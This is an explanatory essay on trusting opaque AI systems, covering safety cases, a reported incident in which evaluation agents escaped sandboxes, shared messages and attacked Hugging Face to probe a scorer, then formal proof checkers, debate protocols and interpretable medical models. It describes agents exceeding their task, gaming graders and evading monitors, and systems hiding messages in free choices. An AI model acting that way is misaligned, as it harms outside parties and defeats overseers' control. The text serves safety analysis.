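For the AI surgeon, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to remove early tumours in hospitals with a certain type of scanner. The hospital could support this with two narrower claims. One is that the AI cures more of these patients than human surgeons do, with a randomised trial as evidence. The other is that staff would notice a sudden fall in its results and take over within minutes, with surprise drills as evidence. A reviewer could then ask whether the trial included elderly patients, or whether the drills took place at night.

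A safety case can include a proof as evidence, but the whole argument doesn't have to be a proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk. A developer can therefore make a safety case without ruling out every exploit, though somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

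In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

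The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards in more detail. Developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data, penalise models that cheat, and track how often models recognise that they are in a test. They should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can rewrite. An alert system should be able to pause a training run before it causes harm.

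OpenAI also advises against showing a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while it works, to the programs that give out rewards. If a model were penalized for writing about cheating, it might learn to cheat without writing about it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss it.

These precautions are sensible, but a complete safety case would also have to argue that they reduce the risk of a particular training run to an acceptable level. The guidelines also don't cover deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether they would be enough but thought that developers who fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice.

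Other developers have made similar commitments. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind sent its response plans to its own safety councils. These companies mostly planned to convince bodies of their own, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator. A weak argument is more likely to pass when the company's own bodies review it, especially if a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

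### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test of this kind caused the sort of harm it was meant to prevent. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each AI agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It relied instead on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

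Many tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet the agents rarely gave up. One stuck agent found a way to leave messages in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and other agents discovered the messages.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym and believed that its scorer would also check how they got the code, so they began looking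 for ways to fool it.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they had treated as a risk, so the attack did not raise their scores.

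Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main attack joined it. A few refused. Another agent hesitated because it thought the action was unauthorised, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause on 19 July. By then, its agents had also taken control of one of its own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

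### What the tests had missed

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents combined several flaws that its testers hadn't found. The behaviour had begun much earlier, in May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. By the end of that month, some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board.

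On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

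Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training continued.

Impossible tasks made this behaviour worse. Unsolved tasks were only 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. A developer who tested the same models only on tasks they could solve might have seen very little of this behaviour.

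Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the internal research model that had driven most of the attack and rebuilt its sandboxes with more layers of isolation. It began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

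Developers who test and repair their systems also incur an alignment tax, some of it only after an accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and that the new security rules have significantly delayed research.

### Did the method fail?

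Critics of testing have a strong case here. The test itself harmed another company, Hugging Face, before OpenAI had released the model that did most of the damage. Hinton's patient can choose which surgeon to trust, but Hugging Face had no choice about the test. OpenAI also had about two months of warnings, and its repair in early July worked for about a day.

The opposite reading is that OpenAI found and corrected a serious fault in a research model it never intended to release. The incident did not affect customers' data or the availability of its products. OpenAI also found that its standard software and instructions for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the products people use, but less so about very large numbers of agents. If the reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would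 remain, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

OpenAI has tested the repair by replaying the July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But like the earlier replay, this one tested the monitors only on a failure OpenAI had already studied.

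A new escape in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The repair had made OpenAI much faster at noticing escapes, but it didn't prevent this one.

Outsiders can't yet confirm how well the new safeguards work. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period excluded the early warnings. According to Greenblatt's separate summary (2026), the investigation also didn't cover how effective the safeguards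 and planned repairs were.

The incident is strong evidence that passing a test isn't reason enough to trust a system if no capable opponent tried to defeat the test. It is weaker evidence against Hinton's argument, which concerns a surgeon whose failures people can count and whose patients aren't trying to make it fail. An agent that searches for weaknesses in its own test is much harder to measure. Quick detection can still limit the damage if people can stop the agent faster than it can cause harm. In July the agents took more than a day after their escape to breach Hugging Face, but a more capable system might need only minutes.

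OpenAI accepts a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor the models, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a system fully aligned with human intentions could escape control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They would set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores on that measure come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

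## The case for trusting only the checker

People can sometimes use a powerful opaque system without trusting it. The system proposes an answer, and a small, trusted program accepts or rejects it. If that program is correct, it doesn't matter how the system found the answer or what it was trying to achieve. The island's grid controller could work this way, with a short program checking the neural network's commands before they reach the battery.

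The approach is most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions to reach 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover two such primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

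In computer science, a *certificate* is information that makes an answer easy to check. Problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates belong to a class called NP. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, because the reader never has to ask the author anything.

### How Lean accepts a proof

A mathematical proof is also a certificate if it leaves out no steps. *Proof assistants* such as Lean help people write proofs in that much detail, and a small part of each assistant, the *kernel*, checks whether a proof is valid.

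Lean treats a statement as a *type*, a description of what would count as evidence for it. For example, evidence that a number is even consists of a number m and a proof that the original number equals 2m. The theorem that two even numbers have an even sum describes a function that takes evidence that a and b are even and returns evidence that a + b is even, and a proof of the theorem is a program for that function.

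If a = 2m and b = 2n, a correct program returns m + n, with a proof that a + b = 2(m + n). The kernel checks that each step of the program receives the type of evidence it needs and that the whole program matches the theorem. An AI system that returned m instead would have to prove that 2m + 2n always equals 2m. It couldn't, so the kernel would reject its proof.

People seldom write such programs by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that search for a proof automatically, and tactics can be long and full of mistakes. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished proof whatever produced it. The kernel may also have bugs, as the kernels of some proof assistants have had. Anyone worried about this can recheck the proof with a kernel written by other people.

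The kernel doesn't check whether a proof's assumptions are reasonable. Lean lets users assume a statement without proving it, and anyone who assumes a contradiction can prove anything. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that write verified software, therefore accepts only proofs whose axioms are all on an approved list. It also copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so that the agent can't pass by weakening the theorem.

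These precautions were necessary. The strongest agent left some specifications unproved, and in 14% of those cases the graders had rejected its attempt as cheating. Some tricks were subtle enough that Ye and colleagues also used a language model to look for them. People who say they trust only the kernel may therefore be trusting these other checks as well.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, which lets a computer safely run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the 100 entries of a certain table, numbered 0 to 99. A programmer then sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy.

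The computer works out from the program's instructions a formula that must hold if the program is to obey the policy, rather than trusting the programmer to supply one. If a loop reads entry i, for instance, the formula requires i to lie between 0 and 99 every time. The program runs only after a small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes this formula.

An attacker might take a program with a valid proof and change its loop to read entry 100. The computer would then derive a different formula, which the old proof wouldn't establish, and would reject the program. If an altered program still passes, it still obeys the policy. The computer needs to check the proof only once, so the program can run at full speed afterwards, whereas the grid controller has to check every decision.

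Russell wants to build such checkers into hardware, so that computers would not run any software without a proof of safety. Each computer could check the software independently, so no central authority would have to approve it. He also suggests that software should not run on computers without a checker, which would give people a reason to switch quickly. But his plan needs policies that cover much more than which entries a program may read, because a chatbot could follow every rule about memory and still help a terrorist.

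### Russell's formal oracle

Proof-carrying code lets an AI system write any program, then rejects those without a valid proof. Russell's *formal oracle* restricts the system earlier, by letting it choose only which mathematically correct inference to make next.

Suppose a user enters three premises: if the pump fails, the pressure drops; if the pressure drops, the valve closes; and the pump has failed. The oracle can conclude that the pressure drops and then that the valve closes. It can also combine the first two premises into "if the pump fails, the valve closes". It can't conclude that the valve stays open, because no valid inference leads to that conclusion. Intelligence is still useful because a hard problem may allow thousands of valid steps at each point, most of which don't help solve it.

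Russell expects such systems to be fairly easy to prove safe. If people ever have to choose between shutting AI down and losing control of it, he suggests these systems as a third option, because they could still help produce safer cars and better medicines.

But the oracle's conclusions are only as reliable as its premises. If the valve has rusted open, the oracle will still conclude that it closes. An oracle that designed medicines would need many premises about the human body, so the dispute over world models would apply to it too. Russell also says that the oracle couldn't lie to people or manipulate them. He is right about lying as long as the premises are true, but his claim about manipulation is too strong, because an oracle can still influence its readers by choosing which true conclusions to present.

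### Can AI supply the proofs?

A checker is useful only if something can produce answers that pass it. ARIA's case for AI-written proofs drew on a test in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). "Vericoding" is their term for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification.

ARIA cited success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. These rates overstate what any single model can do, because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Dafny and Verus also require more trust than Lean, because they rely on automatic solvers, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel.

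Results in Lean have since improved a great deal. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.4 could search Lean's library of mathematics and use up to 50 model calls per task, whereas each model in the original test had five attempts on most tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a rise from 15% to 55% on another Lean benchmark with small computing budgets, mostly due to a better verification method.

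Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and larger projects are still difficult. Ye and colleagues converted 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove everything. The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and the next best agent completed eight. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole project that the agent hadn't discovered. The weaker agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out, so they might have done better with a longer limit.

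In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions but only 201 for the originals. The replacements were legitimate because the specifications didn't require the programs to be fast.

Mathematics provides a larger example. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the papers come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. If a result has a Lean proof, readers mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Otherwise, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument. The same model wrote both kinds of paper, so the only reason to trust some more than others is that a kernel has checked their proofs.

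### Checking by asking questions

Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a checker can sometimes test such a claim by asking questions. Suppose a person who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and an untrustworthy friend claims that they are different colours. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ but has to guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

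This is an *interactive proof*. The friend is the *prover* and the person with the balls is the *verifier*. A good interactive proof is *complete*, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound*, meaning no prover is likely to convince the verifier of a false one.

Interactive proofs exist for a wide range of problems. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's theorem that every problem in the class PSPACE has one. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that any real AI system could produce the proof.

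In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to act as the prover. Their *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. A person has written the verifier and proved it sound, which means it is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer on any input, from any prover, even one that knows the verifier's code. The model's ability to prove its correct answers, however, is measured only on average over the inputs it normally receives, so an attacker might find an input on which it can't produce an answer the verifier accepts.

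Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and the numbers −3 and 7 form a certificate:

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 21 divides both original numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger, which means no wrong answer passes both checks.

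| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the best method, the model gave a correct answer but no valid proof for about 2.6% of inputs. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to prove its answers, but this task doesn't need one, since a short ordinary program can find greatest common divisors exactly. For harder tasks, someone would first have to design a sound verifier. The training methods also require a separate model for each task.

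### Prover-estimator debate

Other questions depend on human judgement, which no verifier can replace. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people could still get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy AI systems by making them compete and criticise each other. He thinks many systems would find it difficult to collude if they had different knowledge and goals and few ways to communicate. There were many agents in the attack on Hugging Face, but they had similar goals and found a way to exchange messages.

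*AI debate* is a more precise version of this idea. One system might write a large program, while another claims that one of its functions gives the wrong result. They narrow their disagreement until a person only has to check, say, which version of a software library the program uses.

A dishonest debater can win by making the disagreement too hard to narrow down. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into four intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of her four claims is false, but Bob, her opponent, doesn't know which, and he loses if he challenges the wrong one.

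*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier job of estimating how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. In this case he can say that each interval has a 25% chance of containing the factor. Alice must then choose an interval and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice says Bob's estimate is too high, and someone could check immediately. She would gain 0.25 if the interval contained no factor, which happens three times in four, and lose 0.75 if it did, so her average gain would be zero. She could do better only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is. In the full protocol, Alice divides the chosen claim again, Bob makes new estimates, and they continue until a person can judge what remains.

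Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about an honest Alice and another about any Alice:

honest Alice's average payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here d measures how many times the debaters divide the problem, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computing power. The honest result holds against every Bob, but it requires Alice to know the answer to every smaller question. The other result covers every strategy Alice might use, including one that divides an easy problem into impossibly hard parts. A suitable Bob can therefore ensure that Alice earns the full amount only if she answers almost every question correctly.

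The number ρ measures how easily errors in the parts of an argument can overturn its conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Errors would have to affect a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 essential steps is far more fragile. Even if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, some step could be wrong every time, so ρ is 100. The protocol may reject a correct argument of this kind because it can't distinguish the argument from a dishonest one.

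The guarantees could be hard to use in practice. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest payoff is only guaranteed to be at least 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that. In the proof, the limit on Bob's computing power also grows about eightfold with each extra part Alice may divide a claim into.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit on a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, so she could still win with a false answer on a rare question. They also assume that the final human judgement is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly, whereas a person reviewing an AI system's answer may make mistakes.

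Mathematicians make mistakes too. An earlier version of the debate paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, but a kernel would not have accepted the faulty proof in the first place.

### What the checker can miss

A valid proof may establish something other than what the user wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is supposed to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

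They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified programs. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included a formal statement of what the result should be. For the rest, the verifier checked other properties, such as whether the program eventually stops. Someone who read only the 99.1% figure could easily believe that Dafny had proved the programs correct.

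Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires each program to refer to a separate specification, which is an improvement. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests, which exposed faults the proofs had missed. Some of these failures may have had causes other than a bad specification.

Specifications are hard for both people and AI systems to write. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that were poor translations of the originals. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but a correct specification for only 52.3%. So even with a trusted checker, a person still has to understand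 what the program is for. As Dalrymple told ARIA, a kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases, but the proof covers only the cases and properties in the specification.

Many tasks have no easy way to check that an answer is correct. A program can confirm that a drug dose is below the safe maximum, but not that it is the best dose for a particular patient. Nobody knows of a short proof that a move in Go is the best one. In such cases a checker can reject some bad answers, but people still have to trust the opaque system to choose well among the rest.

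That choice can be a problem even when every answer meets the specification. Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants by test score, and ten of them have the same score. A checker that confirms only that higher scores come first will accept the ten in any order. The system could always list tied applicants from one town first. It could also hide a message in the order, as the grid controller could in its decimal places. Ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders, more than enough to encode any four-letter word.

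Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. A single biased choice may do little harm, but a system that makes thousands of acceptable choices could steer them all towards a hidden purpose. The problem is easy to solve for the applicants, since a trusted program can shuffle tied names after the check. Randomizing is much harder for a research plan or a large piece of software, because nobody can list all the acceptable versions and pick one at random.

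In *Unexploitable Search*, Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game between AI systems in which, at equilibrium, neither system exploits these free choices. Nobody has to write a specification that leaves only one acceptable answer, but training has to bring the systems close to that equilibrium, and the checker can't confirm that it has by looking at one answer at a time.

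## How much performance trust costs

A checker doesn't change the strong system, and it lowers performance mainly when it rejects a good answer. But some buyers want a kind of trust that no checker can provide. For example, a hospital that wants its doctors to understand how a model reaches its predictions usually has to build a different model. How much worse that model performs depends heavily on the task. On some tables of patient data, the loss is too small to measure, but a language model whose inner connections people can follow needs at least a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary one.

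### The pneumonia study

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could recover at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they trained eight models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. One model was a neural network with about 600 parameters. Another was a formula with ten parameters that used only nine facts about each patient.

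The researchers picked the patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model and counted how many had died. About 11% of all the test patients died, but the death rate among the 30% rated safest was below 1.5% for every model. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whatever share of patients the researchers picked, from 10% to 60%. They compared the other models with *logistic regression*, a standard method that adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. They would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to show that another model really differed from it.

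A neural network did better than logistic regression on a second set of records. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. They compared the models by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who has one of these outcomes a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774.

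Other results from the same study suggest that using a model people can read sacrifices much less performance than the gap of 0.09 implies. A set of readable rules scored 0.851, close enough to the neural network's score that the difference could be chance. Logistic regression had scored higher, at 0.829, when the researchers trained it on only 800 patients. More data shouldn't normally make a method worse, and they suggested that the way they selected its variables might have caused the drop.

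They also estimated how many hospital stays the network's accuracy could prevent. At one level of caution, it would have kept 394 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of those 394 had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those also had a bad outcome. The network therefore seemed to offer 114 fewer hospital stays with no more bad outcomes at home. But at least 114 of its 394 patients had received hospital care, and nobody could know how they would have done without it.

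### Why asthma looked safe

One of the readable models contained a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records contained only the outcomes after that treatment, so models trained on them associated asthma with lower risk.

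Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but intensive care cuts this to 6%. About 11% of all pneumonia patients die, so asthma looks protective. A predicted risk of 6% is accurate as long as doctors keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because of the prediction, 20% of them will die.

More testing on similar records would not have exposed the error, because the test patients had received the same care. A model could score higher by including the dangerous pattern. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that made this possible, namely that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption could easily be false for patients with asthma.

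The rules contained the asthma pattern, so the team was certain the neural networks had learned it too. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and looked safe for the same reason. With logistic regression, a person could correct the asthma error by changing one number.

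This decision meant that no clinical trial tested the neural network, so it is unknown whether the network would have harmed anyone. But its AUC was clearly the wrong basis for the choice, because it measured how well the network predicted patients' outcomes under existing care, which the hospital wanted to change.

### A readable model catches up

Two decades later, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues went back to the 1997 records with a newer kind of readable model called a GA2M. It adds up the contributions of each fact about the patient and of a few pairs of facts that matter jointly. A graph for each fact shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and a heat map does the same for each pair. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs and heat maps, so a doctor could find the graph for asthma, see that it wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk, and redraw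 it.

They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | Can people read it? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

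The GA2M beat both opaque methods on pneumonia and almost exactly matched the better one on return visits. The 1990s neural networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia records, so the GA2M came close to them too.

It also revealed two problems that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. The original team also had readable models, so readability did not guarantee that anyone would notice the problems.

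Errors become harder to notice as models grow. The model for return visits used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues listed the terms that contributed most to a particular patient's risk, which lets a doctor check one prediction. But a reviewer looking for another error like the one about asthma would need about 74 hours to spend a minute on every term.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

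Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks results like these are normal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and past arrests. On well-prepared data of this kind, she argues, deep neural networks often perform no better than short lists of rules.

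Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years in only three situations:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences;
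- the person has more than three past offences.

On records from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the readable model had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The comparison is good evidence that courts don't need a secret questionnaire. It is much weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin says that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predict arrests about as well as readable ones do.

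Readable models can have practical advantages that test scores don't measure, such as needing fewer entries. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. When the team ran different algorithms on the same data, performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when people read the results, found false assumptions about the data and corrected them. The most accurate final models were simple.

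Someone still has to find a simple model that is accurate. Rudin's method looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The CORELS algorithm can find the list with the lowest total of error and penalty, and prove that no other list does better. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data. Any remaining gap on the training data therefore comes from the limits of short rule lists or the chosen λ, not from a poor search.

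Readable models can take far longer to build than other models, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Rudin accepts that they often need more work from experts and computers, but argues that for important decisions this work costs less than using a flawed model. Trust may therefore make development more expensive, even when accuracy doesn't suffer.

Some companies hope to avoid this work by keeping an opaque model and adding a second one that explains it. Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

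She suggests that for certain important decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would be useful even if she is wrong that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth, because buyers would learn how large the trade-off is for each product.

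### Many equally good models

Rudin explains these near-ties using the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

The larger the share of possible models that are accurate enough, the more likely it is that some of them are also short enough to read. Suppose one in every thousand possible models is accurate enough, and a million are short enough to read. If short models are as likely to be accurate as any others, about a thousand models will be both accurate and readable.

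In the 2005 pneumonia study, Cooper and colleagues tested 11 models, and six statistically tied for first place. The six included two neural networks, a set of rules and a simple method that treats every symptom as independent evidence. When methods this different perform about equally well, the data probably allow many good models.

The argument doesn't prove that a readable model exists for any particular task. It holds only if short models are reasonably likely to be accurate, which may not be true for tasks that need a lot of detailed knowledge.

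A large Rashomon set is also a reason to worry about opaque models, because two models can score the same on every test and still behave differently on cases the tests don't cover. One pneumonia model might contain the asthma pattern while another with the same AUC does not, and a buyer who sees only the AUC can't tell which one they bought.

### Images and language

Unlike a table, a photograph has no columns with meaningful names. A rule such as "if the 4,017th pixel is bright, answer dog" is easy to read but useless, because the dog could be anywhere in the picture. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there. She still thinks designers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy. For example, a model could compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, so that a user can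 see which examples led to the answer. But a neural network would still have to judge which parts look alike, and that step could remain opaque.

Image models need this kind of scrutiny as much as the pneumonia models did. Rudin describes a network for medical X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and described the type of X-ray machine, not the patient. A map of the areas that influenced the network, a popular kind of explanation, might have drawn attention to the word. But such maps show only where the network gets its information, not how it uses it. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a husky looks essentially the same as the map for a flute in the same picture.

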